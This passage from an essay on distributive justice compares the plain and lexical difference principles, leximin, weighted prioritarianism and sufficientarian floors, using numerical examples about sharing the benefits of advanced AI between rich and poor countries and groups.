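Both versions of the difference principle require only comparisons of level, such as the judgement that Low is worse off than Middle, while a simple sum requires comparisons of gains and losses. Sen pointed out that we cannot apply either version if we can compare only gains and losses. We can apply all the rules, and so have to choose between them, only when we can compare levels as well as gains and losses.

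The lexical version needs more comparisons of level than the plain one, because we may have to rank every position from the poorest country to the richest, not just find the lowest. We must also be able to tell when two positions are exactly equal, because the rule moves up a rank only then. This is demanding for an index that covers dozens of countries, although we can stop at the first difference.

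Leximin needs very little information about gains and losses, which can itself serve as an argument for it. d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that a rule must be either leximin or leximax, which starts with the best-off and works down, if it uses only comparisons of level, satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity, ignores people whom a choice does not affect, and ranks any two options independently of the others. Almost nobody would defend leximax, so this result supports leximin without assuming Hammond equity. If we replace comparisons of level with comparisons of gains and keep the other conditions, the only possible rule is the simple sum.

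This argument depends on our being unable to compare gains, and usually we can, at least roughly. Sen observed that the objection to leximin weakens as our notion of differences in welfare becomes hazier, but sometimes the differences are clear. If a scheme raises a poor household's income by a dollar a year and costs a slightly less poor household a thousand, we know which change is larger, and leximin requires us to ignore this. d'Aspremont and Gevers considered whether leximin might reduce the cost of gathering information, and concluded that the saving is "illusory" once we allow any comparisons between people.

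Sen objected in 1974 that utilitarians count only gains and losses and ignore how well off people are, while Rawls's rule does the reverse, and most of us care about both. In his example, Low has 12 points, Middle 30 and High 120. We take 40 points from High and 0.1 from Low and give it all to Middle, which leaves Low with 11.9, Middle with 70.1 and High with 80. Low is slightly worse off, but the gap between Middle and High shrinks from 90 points to less than 10. Sen thought a reasonable rule should accept some trade of this kind, if the transfer from the top is large enough and the one from the bottom small enough, but neither version of the difference principle ever does.

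### How often do the lowest positions tie?

If ties at the bottom hardly ever occur, the tie-break hardly matters. Some evidence comes from research on search engines and recommendation systems, where researchers routinely compare large numbers of distributions. They usually judge a system by its average score over many queries. In *Pessimistic Evaluation*, Diaz (2024) proposed looking at the queries it handles worst, and cited Rawls for the idea.

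One of Diaz's examples is a 2021 contest in which teams submitted systems for finding relevant passages of text. A system's score on each query reflected how well it ordered its first ten results, and its worst-case score was its lowest on any query. On worst-case score, 83% of the submissions tied. Diaz explains that most systems score zero on at least one query, either because different systems fail on different queries or because some queries are too hard for all of them.

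He then counted ties on 24 sets of search results and three recommendation tasks, using a different score based on how high the relevant items appear in the whole list. In the same 2021 contest, 51 of the 63 submissions tied on their minimum, and none tied under leximin. In each of the three recommendation tasks, all 21 systems tied on their minimum, and again none tied under leximin. A few ties remain under leximin in other contests. In one from 2017, 6 of 75 submissions tied under leximin, compared with 16 on the minimum.

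These figures concern the ranking of search systems, with queries in place of people, so they don't show how often two economic policies would leave the poorest equally well off. They do illustrate how a tie can come from the measure. A score that cannot go below zero will produce ties whenever something fails completely under every option. A measure such as "has access to an advanced AI model" would also produce a tie for a country that no scheme reaches, whereas two estimates of that country's average income would almost never match to the dollar.

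Diaz also suggested a smoothed leximin for cases where the lowest score is uncertain. We add up the lowest two positions, or the lowest ten, and compare the sums instead of the lowest positions alone, moving up the list if they tie. With the lowest two, A scores 42, B scores 57 and C scores 44, so B comes first and C loses its advantage. The smoothed rule still satisfies strong Pareto. But it can go against the worst-off, as it does here, and adding positions requires comparable units, which leximin doesn't need. It also still has a jump wherever two sums tie, unless the sum includes everyone.

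### Is priority to the worst-off egalitarian?

The philosopher Douglas McKerlie doubted that maximin and leximin are strongly egalitarian, though people often describe them that way. He argued that if we care about equality, we should object to inequality between any two groups, and that it is then hard to see why we should judge inequality only by its effect on the worst-off.

The doubt applies to Hammond equity too. Suppose we start from B, raise Low from 12 to 12.1 and lower Middle from 45 to 12.2. Hammond equity supports this change because it narrows the gap between the two. But the change also widens the gap between Middle and High, who stays at 120. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same, rises from about 0.41 to 0.50.

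Bertil Tungodden asked in 2000 whether leximin is the only option for an egalitarian, and derived it from premises about equality. In 2005 he and Vallentyne derived maximin from simpler premises. They assumed that Pareto improvements always make a distribution more just, and that when neither of two distributions would be a Pareto improvement on the other, even if people swapped places, the more equal one is more just. They also assumed that perfect equality is more equal than any other distribution.

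We can see how maximin follows by comparing B and C with a distribution that gives everyone 12.5. C is better than the equal distribution for all three groups, so C is more just. The equal distribution is better than B for Low but worse for the others, so neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, and the equal one is more just. Therefore C is more just than B. The same reasoning works for any two schemes with different minimums, because we can always set an equal distribution at a level between those minimums. This argument looks like a direct reply to McKerlie.

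The problem is the premise that equality decides every case the Pareto principle leaves open. Suppose one scheme gives the three groups 11.9, 12.1 and 12.1, and another gives them 12, 12 and 500. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, however the shares are assigned to the groups. The first is far more equal, so by the premise it is more just. But maximin and leximin both select the second, because its lowest share is 0.1 higher. Unless we say that 12, 12 and 500 is the more equal distribution, the premises that seemed to establish maximin also contradict it.

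An egalitarian could keep the derivation by limiting it to distributions that a reasonably just society might produce. Rawls's chain connection is a limit of this kind, but the egalitarian would then have to show that the awkward cases never come up. A more natural response is to weaken the premise and treat equality as one reason among others, to be weighed against the total benefit. An egalitarian then need not accept leximin, since a large gain in equality or in total benefit might justify a small loss to the worst-off.

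A supporter of the difference principle can also concede the point about equality. Rawls did not need to claim that the gap between Low and High is bad in itself, only that the people at the bottom have the strongest claim on any arrangement. On that view, 12, 12 and 500 is better because the worst-off have more, and the 500 is irrelevant. This defence of both versions of the principle is coherent, but it gives up the support that a dislike of inequality seemed to offer, and the supporter must still explain why a tenth of a point should decide the choice.

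## Would weighted priority do better than either?

Under weighted priority, a tenth of a point counts for more when it goes to Low than to anyone else, but the choice also depends on the sizes of the gains and losses.

### Parfit's Priority View

The best-known statement of the idea is Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995), a lecture he gave in 1991. He began with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful condition. The family can move to a city, where the ill child can get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child will flourish and gain more than the ill child would in the city.

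| Move | Healthy child | Ill child |
|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 |

The simple sum is higher for the suburb, at 34 against 30. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the ill child, and called choosing the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit pointed out that we can prefer the city without caring about equality. On what he called the Priority View, "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are", so the ill child's gain matters more because she is badly off, and it would matter just as much if she had no brother. Parfit compared this to people high in the mountains, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

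If the better-off suffer a loss that helps nobody, people who think inequality is bad in itself have to admit that the loss is good in one respect, because it narrows the gap. On the Priority View, nothing about the loss is good. The Priority View also applies between people who have nothing to do with each other. Parfit imagined a world whose two halves don't know of each other, and compared everyone having 140 with one half having 100 and the other 200. Someone who holds the Priority View can prefer the first, though its total is lower, without having to explain why inequality between strangers is bad.

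Parfit did not say how much extra weight the worse-off should get. He accepted that large enough benefits to the better-off could outweigh benefits to the worse-off, and that we must use our judgement to decide what is large enough.

### What the formula guarantees

Later writers expressed the view as the formula g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ), where g is concave, meaning here that it always rises but ever more slowly.

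Strong Pareto holds because g always rises, so the total increases whenever someone gains and nobody loses. Continuity holds because a small change in anyone's position changes the total only slightly. For example, B still comes first if Low gets 12.001 instead of 12 under A.

Weighted priority satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, which Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, traces to the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. The principle, which is close to the test Sen used, holds that taking some amount from a better-off person and giving exactly that amount to a worse-off person is an improvement, as long as the transfer does not reverse their order or affect anyone else. Because g flattens at higher levels, the recipient's part of the total rises by more than the giver's falls. A simple sum does not satisfy the principle because the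 transfer leaves the total unchanged. The plain difference principle does not satisfy it either, as the transfer from High to Middle showed.

Adler defends the principle by comparing the two people's claims. Both stand to gain or lose the same amount, so they differ only in how well off they are. If that matters at all, the worse-off person has the stronger claim. The principle is a much weaker requirement than Hammond equity, which ignores the sizes of the gain and the loss.

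Weighted priority takes the sizes of gains and losses into account, so it violates Hammond equity. Starting from B, suppose we lower Middle from 45 to 30 and raise Low by a small amount. Whatever g we use, Middle's loss reduces the total by a fixed amount, and we can make Low's gain small enough to add less than that.

The formula also meets Sen's condition, which philosophers call separability, that people unaffected by a choice should have no influence on it. Low has 12 under both A and B, so we can leave Low out and compare only Middle and High. The plain difference principle is not separable. It ranks A and B equally only because Low is at the bottom. If Low had 50 under both, Middle would be worst off, with 30 under A and 45 under B, and the principle would favor B.

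Some rules weight people by their rank, not by how well off they are. Such a rule might count the lowest position three times, the next twice and the highest once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives an example that shows why these rules violate separability. In the first option, Able has 50 and Baker has 100. In the second, Able has 54 and Baker has 90. Rick has 70 in both. The weighted totals are 390 and 392, so the second option wins. If Rick has 10 instead, the totals are 230 and 228, so the first option wins, though nothing has changed for Able or Baker.

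| Rule | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plain difference principle | No | No | Yes |
| Lexical difference principle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weights by rank | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weighted priority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to the encyclopedia, any rule that satisfies these three conditions, along with strong Pareto and anonymity, must be a form of weighted priority. The argument does not determine which form, because every concave, strictly increasing g satisfies all five conditions.

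### B or C?

Economists often use a family of functions named after Anthony Atkinson. A person with u points adds u^(1−e)/(1−e) to the total, or the logarithm of u when e is 1. The number e sets the strength of the priority, and when e is 0 the total is the simple sum. An extra point to someone with u points is worth u^(−e), so a point at 12 is worth 10 times as much as a point at 120 when e is 1, 100 times when e is 2, and 1,000 times when e is 3.

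| e | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | 177 | 116 | B |
| 1 | 10.13 | 11.08 | 10.28 | B |
| 2 | −0.1310 | −0.1139 | −0.1231 | B |
| 3 | −0.00413 | −0.00375 | −0.00358 | C |

The totals are negative when e is above 1, and the one closest to zero is best. They are comparable only within a row.

At e = 2, each group adds −1/u. Moving from B to C adds 0.0064 for Low but subtracts 0.0100 for Middle and 0.0056 for High, so B is better. At e = 3, each group adds −1/(2u²). The move now adds 0.00051 for Low and subtracts 0.00027 for Middle and 0.00006 for High, so C is better. The ranking switches between e = 2.6 and e = 2.7.

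Adler and Norheim explain in *Prioritarianism in Practice* that the choice of function can take us from nearly utilitarian to nearly the absolute priority of leximin. With Atkinson's family, we approach leximin by raising e. Suppose two lists of positive numbers, each ranked from lowest to highest, match until a rank where one has 13 and the other has 12. When e is above 1, each position in effect adds a penalty of u^(−(e−1)), and the list with the smaller total penalty wins. The penalty at 12 is (13/12)^(e−1) times the penalty at 13, and this ratio grows without limit as e rises. In the list with 13, the penalties at higher ranks are never larger than the one at 13. So once the ratio exceeds the number of positions from that rank up, the list with 13 must win, whatever the rest of the other list contains.

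As e grows, the ranking approaches leximin rather than plain maximin, since B ranks above A at every value of e. But no finite e matches leximin in every case, because a small enough gain to the worst-off can always be outweighed by larger gains to people who are better off.

### Who decides how much priority?

The most common complaint is that we have no way to determine what e should be. Parfit admitted this, and noted that Rawls called such views "intuitionist", meaning that they rely on a sense of balance and offer no method for reaching it.

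Our judgements about particular cases can at least narrow the range of e. With Atkinson's family of functions, we should choose the city for Nagel's children only if e is above a threshold between 1.8 and 1.9. Preferring 140 for everyone in Parfit's divided world requires an e above one between 1.1 and 1.2. Someone who would choose the city but also prefers B to C should therefore have an e of roughly 1.9 to 2.6. Judgements about wasteful transfers also limit e. At e = 1, taking a point from High at 120 is worthwhile if just over a tenth of it reaches Low at 12, and at e = 2 just over a hundredth is enough. Anyone who thinks it wrong to waste 95% of a transfer between these two groups needs an e below about 1.3. If they would also choose the city, they have to change one of the two judgements or reject this family of functions.

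Rawls also had a political objection. He thought a conception of justice should be public, so that citizens know its principles and can check whether their institutions satisfy them. He also thought that people who weigh competing principles differently hold different conceptions of justice, and that their own situation influences which balance they think is right. The difference principle leaves less to argue about, because officials only have to identify the least advantaged group and ask which arrangement would do most for it. With weights, the owners of a profitable AI firm could sincerely argue for e = 1 and the government of a poor country for e = 3, and there would be no agreed way to settle the dispute.

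This is a good argument for agreeing on a rule early, but a weaker one against weights. Governments could fix e before anyone knows who will profit, just as they could adopt the difference principle then, and the rule would be just as public. Adler and Norheim add that weighted priority, unlike leximin, gives each outcome a single score. The plain difference principle is still simpler, but it also relies on disputed weights whenever the index of advantage combines income with things like health and access to technology. Rawls hoped to keep that problem small by considering only what the least favoured would prefer. The problem is larger if we first have to work out which of several dozen countries is the worst off.

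Simplicity also cannot justify the content of the rule, because maximizing the simple sum is just as clear and Rawls rejected it. Parfit doubted that absolute priority makes sense unless we care about equality, since otherwise it is hard to see why the smallest benefit to the worst-off should count "for infinitely more" than much larger benefits to others. He found a possible answer in the work of the philosopher Brian Barry. On this view, we start from equality and allow departures only if they are not worse for the worst-off, who therefore have a veto.

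The veto doesn't settle the choice between B and C, though. If equality would give everyone 10, Low does better under both and so has no reason to veto either. To get to the difference principle, we have to give Low a veto over every later comparison too, and starting from equality does not justify that.

### Measuring gains

Weighted priority requires comparing the sizes of benefits as well as how well off people are. Parfit assumed that each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit, so someone who goes from 99 to 100 gains as much as someone who goes from 9 to 10. Dollars are different because a dollar usually does more for a poor person. Parfit distinguished two reasons for giving it to the poor person. The benefit will probably be larger, and a benefit of any given size matters more when it goes to someone badly off, but g should reflect only the second reason.

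The philosopher John Broome questioned whether weighted priority differs from utilitarianism at all, because we could always call the weighted value g(x) "well-being" and add it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we have to settle the measure of well-being before choosing the moral rule, not design it to match the rule's verdicts. This reply is sound, but it puts a heavy burden on whoever builds the well-being index. If the designers use the logarithm of income because they want to favour the poor, applying g to the index counts that concern twice.

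Rankings under Atkinson's family also depend on where zero is set. Doubling every score doesn't change them, but subtracting the same number from every score can. If statisticians decide that the zero of the index should be 10 points higher, B becomes 2, 35 and 110, and C becomes 3, 21 and 62. At e = 2, the penalties then add up to 0.538 for B and 0.397 for C, so C now ranks above B, even though the gaps between the groups haven't changed. Income has a natural zero, but an index of income, health and computing access may not.

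Adler also notes that the Pigou-Dalton principle can conflict with Pareto when we apply it to some goods other than well-being. This can happen when people value the goods in the index differently.

These are serious difficulties, but rough measurement is often enough. Weighted priority ranks B above C at every value of e from 0 to 2.6, and at e = 2 it still does so if C gives Low 14 instead of 13. The difference principle can be more sensitive to errors, because its choice between B and C depends only on whether Low gets more than 12 under C.

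### Many small gains

Suppose one person falls from 12 points to 6 while some people at 120 each gain one point. Most of us would call the loss serious and the gains slight. Under weighted priority, the gains will outweigh the loss if enough people receive them.

| e | People at 120 whose one-point gains outweigh the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84 |
| 2 | 1,211 |
| 3 | 18,226 |

Raising e increases the number of people required, but some number is always enough. This is a real worry with AI, which could bring small conveniences to billions of people.

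The problem doesn't appear in the three schemes because their groups are the same size. If Middle and High each had twice as many people as Low, we would count their terms twice, and B would rank above C even at e = 3.

The lexical difference principle protects the person who falls to 6, but it protects the worst-off just as firmly from trivial losses. In the encyclopedia's example, it would use a pill to stop one patient's headaches from getting slightly worse rather than to cure any number of slightly better-off patients of a serious illness. A critic might want a rule under which trivial gains could never add up to outweigh a serious loss, but large gains could outweigh a trivial loss. Neither leximin nor weighted priority meets both conditions. Weighted priority at least depends on the size of each person's gain or loss, and a higher e makes the worst cases rarer.

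### A floor with something above it

A floor is another way to protect people from serious losses. Sufficientarianism holds that what matters most is that everyone has enough. The version the encyclopedia describes first compares schemes by a weighted total that counts anyone above the floor as if they were exactly at it. Only if these totals tie does it compare what people have above the floor, using either a simple sum or a second weighted total. People below the floor therefore have absolute priority over people above it, but not over each other. In experiments where people choose a rule before they know their own position, many choose some kind of floor.

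The results depend on the height of the floor. The table below uses logarithms below the floor and a simple sum above it.

| Floor | Best scheme | The rule behaves like |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or lower | B | The simple sum, because everyone has enough |
| 13 | C | The difference principle, because only Low is ever below the floor |
| 40 | B | Weighted priority among people below the floor |
| 120 or higher | B | Weighted priority for everyone |

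If the mixed rule used weights above the floor, the first row would be pure weighted priority, so C would win at e = 3. At a floor of 13, the mixed rule also resembles the lexical version in ranking B above A when Low has 12 under both schemes, but it breaks the tie differently. If another scheme gives the groups 12, 29 and 500, the mixed rule ranks it above A, while the lexical version ranks A higher because Middle has 30 under A and 29 under the other scheme.

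The floor satisfies strong Pareto but brings back the sudden jump in priority. Suppose Low has 12.999 and the floor is 13. Giving Low the last thousandth of a point takes priority over any benefit to people above the floor, but once Low reaches 13, Low has no special claim if we use a simple sum above the floor. The sum also violates Pigou-Dalton above the floor, which weighting benefits to the worse off more heavily would avoid. It is hard to believe that priority changes so much at one exact point, though a floor set at basic needs is easier to defend than most.

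Van Parijs, in *Unjust inequalities. Is maximin the answer?*, asks how anyone could decide that the worst-off have enough. Even if they do have enough, he sees no reason to give others more when the worst-off could have it instead. He thinks the dispute may not matter much in practice, because nobody would claim that everyone in the world has enough, so a floor rule would lead to much the same choices as maximin. He makes an exception for governments that try to minimise the number of people below a poverty line. If the line were 13, they could do best by lifting nine people from 12.9 to 13 while ignoring someone at 3, so they would help the least poor first.

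His claim that the two rules agree holds when only the poorest group is below the floor. If several groups are below it, a floor rule has to weigh their gains against each other and need not favour the very worst-off. Suppose the floor is 40. Middle has 31 under C and 45 under B, but the 45 counts as only 40. The rule still chooses B, because Middle's 9-point gain counts for more than the one point Low loses.

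## Who are the worst-off when benefits are shared across the world?

Rawls adopted something close to a floor for relations between countries. *The Law of Peoples* (1999) contains no international difference principle, so anyone who wants to apply the difference principle to AI benefits across the world needs an argument that he did not accept.

### Does priority to the worst-off cross borders?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* describes Rawls's second original position, in which the parties represent whole peoples and do not know how large, rich or powerful their own people is. Rawls thought they would agree to respect each other's independence, keep treaties, honour human rights and help societies that are too poor or badly governed to sustain just or decent institutions. He thought they would not insist that inequalities between peoples help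 the poorest. The parties know that their peoples have enough resources to be "well-ordered", meaning roughly that they can sustain just or decent institutions, and Rawls held that peoples need no more than that.

This duty of assistance ends once every society is well-ordered, whereas the difference principle never stops applying. Rawls believed that a country's prosperity depends mainly on its political culture and institutions, so he expected know-how and advice to do more good than money. If Low, Middle and High are all well-ordered, his theory gives no general reason to prefer A, B or C. Rawls does object to inequalities that damage relations between peoples, for instance by preventing poor countries from negotiating treaties as equals. High's 120 points under B could be unjust for that reason if they came with control over technology that everyone else depended on.

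Rawls stopped there partly because well-ordered countries choose how much to save and how to educate their children, and he thought it disrespectful to make one of them compensate another for the results. He also denied that the international realm has anything like the basic structure that the difference principle regulates.

The argument from respect is incomplete because people in the undemocratic societies that Rawls counted as well-ordered may be poor as a result of policies they had no part in choosing. It also looks weaker for AI than for ordinary growth. Leading AI companies cluster in a few places, so a country could save and educate as diligently as any other and still have none. *Global justice without end?* (2005) accepts that international duties should have a cutoff but argues that Rawls set it too low, and that rich societies must keep helping until a poor one respects the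 right to an adequate standard of living, not merely to subsistence.

Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge argued that Rawls should have applied the difference principle to the whole world. Rawls held that being born into a poor family does not justify worse prospects, and they argued that being born in a poor country is just as accidental. They also thought that international trade has a basic structure, because its rules determine who gets the advantages of cooperation. Beitz concluded that the parties in the original position should not know their nationality. They would then choose global institutions that do as much as possible for the worst-off representative person in the world.

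Brian Barry replied that trade does not create duties of this kind. The prehistoric Beaker people exchanged pottery and weapons with distant partners, but we would hardly say that they and their partners belonged to a single cooperative enterprise. Other critics hold that demanding principles of distribution exist to justify a state's coercion of its citizens, and that nobody exercises comparable power over the world. Thomas Nagel went further and denied that justice applies at all without a sovereign authority. He thought we owe foreigners only humanitarian help, such as preventing starvation.

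Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, dispute Nagel's view. They argue that countries must accept the World Trade Organization's rules as a whole or lose access to world markets, so leaving isn't a real option, and the rules bind people much as laws do. AI could create a similar relationship if a handful of suppliers set the terms on which most of the world's hospitals and schools operate. But Cohen and Sabel do not conclude that the difference principle applies globally. They think international institutions owe people "inclusion", which is more than humanitarian aid but less than the equality that fellow citizens can demand.

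Simon Caney argues that shared institutions are irrelevant to whether inequality is unfair. He imagines two societies, one prosperous and the other very poor, that know of each other but have no contact. He then compares one person from each. They have the same abilities and needs and work equally hard, yet one has far more. Caney cannot see how that could be fair. Michael Blake's counterexample is a perfectly just world in which Atlantis rises from the sea, inhabited by people who own diamonds. It seems odd that a just world should become unjust merely because the newcomers are richer.

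The example counts more against equality than against priority for the worst-off. If the diamonds could help people who are badly off, there is a reason to share them that has nothing to do with envy. That reason weakens as the worst-off become more comfortable, but the difference principle would still require sharing the diamonds however comfortable those people were.

Miller (2005), in *Against global egalitarianism*, rejects the idea that people with similar talent and motivation should have equivalent opportunities in every society. He argues that we have no neutral way to measure opportunities across cultures, and that pursuing this goal systematically would leave no room for national self-determination. The measurement problem also affects a global difference principle, which has to compare positions in different countries, but it is less serious for the worst-off, since hunger and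 early death are bad in every culture. *Does Global Egalitarianism Provide an Impractical and Unattractive Ideal of Justice?* (2008) explains that Miller's alternative is a minimum set of basic rights.

These disagreements matter less now than they would after a great success with AI. According to figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite, one person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day, so even the humanitarian duties Nagel accepts are a reason to send some benefits to the poorest. If AI made everyone secure, Rawls and Miller would demand little more for the worst-off, while Beitz would still want institutions that raised their position. Only under a principle like his would the choice between the plain and lexical versions still matter between countries, however well off everyone became. On a view with a cutoff, once all three groups are above it, the difference between A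 and B may not be a matter of justice.

### Five arguments for a universal claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh avoid relying on one side of this debate. Their July 2026 paper gives five arguments that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology.

| Argument | Basis of the claim | When basic needs are met |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | People have rights to essentials such as food, health and education, and technology is often the best way to secure them | The claim ends |
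| Global benefit | It is wrong to withhold an enormous good that one could provide at little cost | The claim continues |
| Circumstances of birth | It is unfair that place of birth largely decides people's prospects | The claim continues while unchosen inequality remains |
| Tree of knowledge | Inventors draw on knowledge and work from all over the world | The claim continues, because it rests on contribution |
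| Global economic institutions | The world economy is unjust, and those who benefit from it should help to put that right | It depends on what global justice requires |

They say explicitly that the human rights argument is "capped" and the arguments from benefit and birth are not. The last two entries follow from the premises of those arguments.

The cap can also change over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that what counts as a decent minimum depends partly on the technology of the time. If AI made much better health care cheap, people might become entitled to it.

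The other arguments also have limits. Advanced AI is expensive to build, so a developer could deny that sharing it costs little. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that we should judge the cost relative to the gains, which could be vast, although they accept that some philosophers care about the absolute cost. The argument from birth relies on facts such as UNICEF's finding that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. Many people agree that this is unfair but doubt that unfairness alone creates a duty to act. The tree of knowledge argument is harder to apply to young children and remote islanders, who may have contributed nothing to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace every contribution, so benefiting everyone is the best practical way to repay those who did contribute.

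Their conclusion does not favor either version of the difference principle. It compares what people have with what they would have had without the technology, while the difference principle compares the available arrangements with one another. Suppose that without AI Low would have 10 points, Middle 28 and High 60. Everyone then gains under A, B and C, so all three satisfy the claim, provided that two points are a significant gain for Low. If Low would have had 12 anyway, A and B both violate it, because Low gains nothing from AI under either. But the claim doesn't rank A against B, so it is compatible with both the plain version, which ranks them equally, and the lexical version, which ranks B higher.

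The five arguments also support different shares. Someone who accepts the global benefit argument because they think we should do the most good overall will choose B, which has the largest total. The argument from birth counts against B, which has the widest gaps. If High contributed most to AI, the tree of knowledge argument may justify giving High more. The argument from economic institutions leads to a global difference principle if Beitz is right about justice, and to something weaker if Miller or Cohen and Sabel are. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh name several things that affect how much each person is owed, including the size of the benefit and whether governments are doing their part, but give no formula for combining them.

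### Countries, groups and persons

The claim belongs to individuals, and a rise in national income does not guarantee that any particular person benefits.

Suppose the poorest country consists of a city and a rural area with equal populations, at 20 and 4 points respectively. A richer country has 30 points in its city and 18 in its rural area. An AI programme could support offices and hospitals in the poor country's city, or bring crop advice and medical diagnosis to its villages.

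| Option | Poor country's city | Poor country's villages | Poor country's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| City programme | 26 | 4 | 15 |
| Village programme | 20 | 6 | 13 |

In this example, the choice of unit matters more than the choice between the rules. If the parties are countries and we measure each by its average, both versions of the difference principle favour the city programme, because the poorest country averages 15 under it and 13 under the village programme. Yet that country's poorest people stay at 4 under the city programme. If the parties are the four groups, both versions favour the village programme. Weighted priority favours the city programme at every e when applied to the two national averages, but it favours the village programme when applied to the four groups with e at 1.

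National averages would also hide anyone at 4 in the richer country, so a rule that identifies only the poorest country would miss them.

If we care about the worst-off because of what their lives are like, we have to look at the people within each country. Countries are still a practical unit for sharing benefits, because governments sign the agreements, collect the data and run many of the clinics and schools through which benefits would arrive. Rawls also had a moral reason to focus on countries, since he thought that peoples deserve respect as self-governing bodies.

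Identifying the worst-off as individuals creates a different difficulty. At almost any time, somebody in the world is dying in great pain from a disease that no available treatment can relieve. If that person is the worst-off under every policy, the plain difference principle ranks all policies equally, and the lexical version moves up to the next person, who may be beyond help too. It would also be impossible to rank eight billion individual positions. Using groups avoids both problems because it averages out the extreme cases, provided that the groups are narrow enough that a capital city's wealth doesn't mask a village's poverty.

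### Where does the least advantaged group end?

Rawls used groups for reasons of this kind. He wrote that the parties in the original position would treat the difference principle as a "limited aggregative principle" and would not take the least advantaged to be "literally the worst off individual". He suggested that the group might include everyone with less than half the median income and wealth, or everyone with less than the average unskilled worker has. He conceded that any such line is partly arbitrary, but thought we may at some point appeal to practical considerations.

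When the least advantaged group has several members, a rule can add up or average their positions, so a gain to one poor person can make up for a loss to another. Tungodden and Vallentyne asked how far such a rule can depart from leximin. They assumed very little about how to combine benefits within the group, only that one arrangement is more just than another if everyone in the least advantaged group under either arrangement does at least as well under the first, and at least one of them does better. What happens to people outside the group makes no difference.

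This is enough to cause a problem if we define the group relative to the average. If the group contains everyone below the average, we can get from B to C in the following steps.

| Distribution | Low | Middle | High | Average | Below the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 45 | 120 | 59 | Low and Middle |
| First step | 12.1 | 50 | 50 | 37.4 | Low |
| Second step | 12.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | Low |
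| C | 13 | 31 | 72 | 38.7 | Low and Middle |

The first step helps Low and Middle and takes 70 points from High, who is outside the group. Middle then has as much as High, so Middle is also outside the group. The second step can therefore take 37.5 points from each of them to give Low 0.3 points. The last step helps everybody. Each distribution is therefore more just than the one above it, and unless we accept circular rankings, B cannot be more just than C.

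Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that this happens whenever the line is a percentage of the average, up to 100%, or of the median or any other percentile. If the worst-off belong to the group under both arrangements, the arrangement that gives them less can never be more just. So a rule that seemed to allow trade-offs among the poor ends up very close to leximin. If an AI agreement gave absolute priority to countries below half the world average, it would be hard to avoid giving nearly absolute priority to the very poorest of them.

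Placing the line a fixed distance above the lowest position avoids the result. Tungodden and Vallentyne describe a rule that adds up everyone's points, counting those above the line only to break ties. With a line 25 points above the lowest position, B scores 12 + 37 + 37 = 86 and C scores 13 + 31 + 38 = 82, so B wins even though Low gets less in B. The same is true for any distance of more than 21 points.

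But the line is at 37 for B and 38 for C, and it seems odd to use different lines in a single comparison. Tungodden and Vallentyne tried using one line for each pair, two points above the lowest position in either distribution, and found that the rankings can form a circle. Among six people, (1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) beats (2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4) by 16 to 15. The second distribution beats (2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) by 18 to 17, and this third distribution beats the first by 17 to 16. They do not know whether any rule with a shared line can avoid circles and still permit trade-offs against the very worst-off.

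A fixed poverty line, such as $3 a day, allows trade-offs within the group without these complications, because the line is the same for every distribution. It amounts to a floor, so priority jumps suddenly at the line.

### The lowest level and the largest loss

Rules based on levels start with the people in the lowest position. They don't start with a translator in a rich country whose work disappears, even though people often describe the worst-off from AI as those it harms most. In the example below, AI reduces the translator's position from 60 to 35, while a farmer in a poor country gains nothing and an engineer gains a great deal. A fund takes 10 points from the engineer and can help either of the others.

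| Situation | Farmer | Translator | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12 | 60 | 90 |
| AI without a fund | 12 | 35 | 140 |
| Fund helps the farmer | 20 | 35 | 130 |
| Fund helps the translator | 12 | 45 | 130 |

Under both versions of the difference principle, the fund should help the farmer, because 20 is more than 12. The same is true under weighted priority when e is 1 or more. Under a simple sum, the fund should help the translator, whose gain of 10 exceeds the farmer's gain of 8. Minimizing the largest loss also means helping the translator, since she loses 25 points if the fund helps the farmer and 15 if it helps her.

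The farmer's claim depends partly on how much of the fund's money would reach him. If bad roads and corrupt officials waste most of it, he would end up with 14 instead of 20. Under the difference principle, the money still goes to him, but under weighted priority it now goes to the translator when e is 1.4 or less. If the fund couldn't reach him at all, the plain difference principle would rank helping the translator and leaving the money with the engineer equally. The lexical version would favor helping the translator, because she is the second worst-off.

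She also does better under a rule that applies only within her country. She is the worse-off of the two in the rich country, so a domestic difference principle would direct the fund to her. This roughly follows from Rawls's combination of a strong principle at home and a limited duty abroad, as long as the farmer's society is well-ordered. But she would receive the fund because she is worse off, not because she lost her job, so if a cleaner in the same country had 30 points, the cleaner would come first.

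Some people will think that the loss itself gives her a claim. She trained for a career and took on commitments that she can no longer meet, and she bore a risk from which the engineer profited. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also mention, among further arguments, that developers may owe compensation to people they expose to risk. But a rule based only on losses would be hard to defend, because it would compensate an engineer who fell from 200 to 170 before a farmer who fell from 12 to 7.

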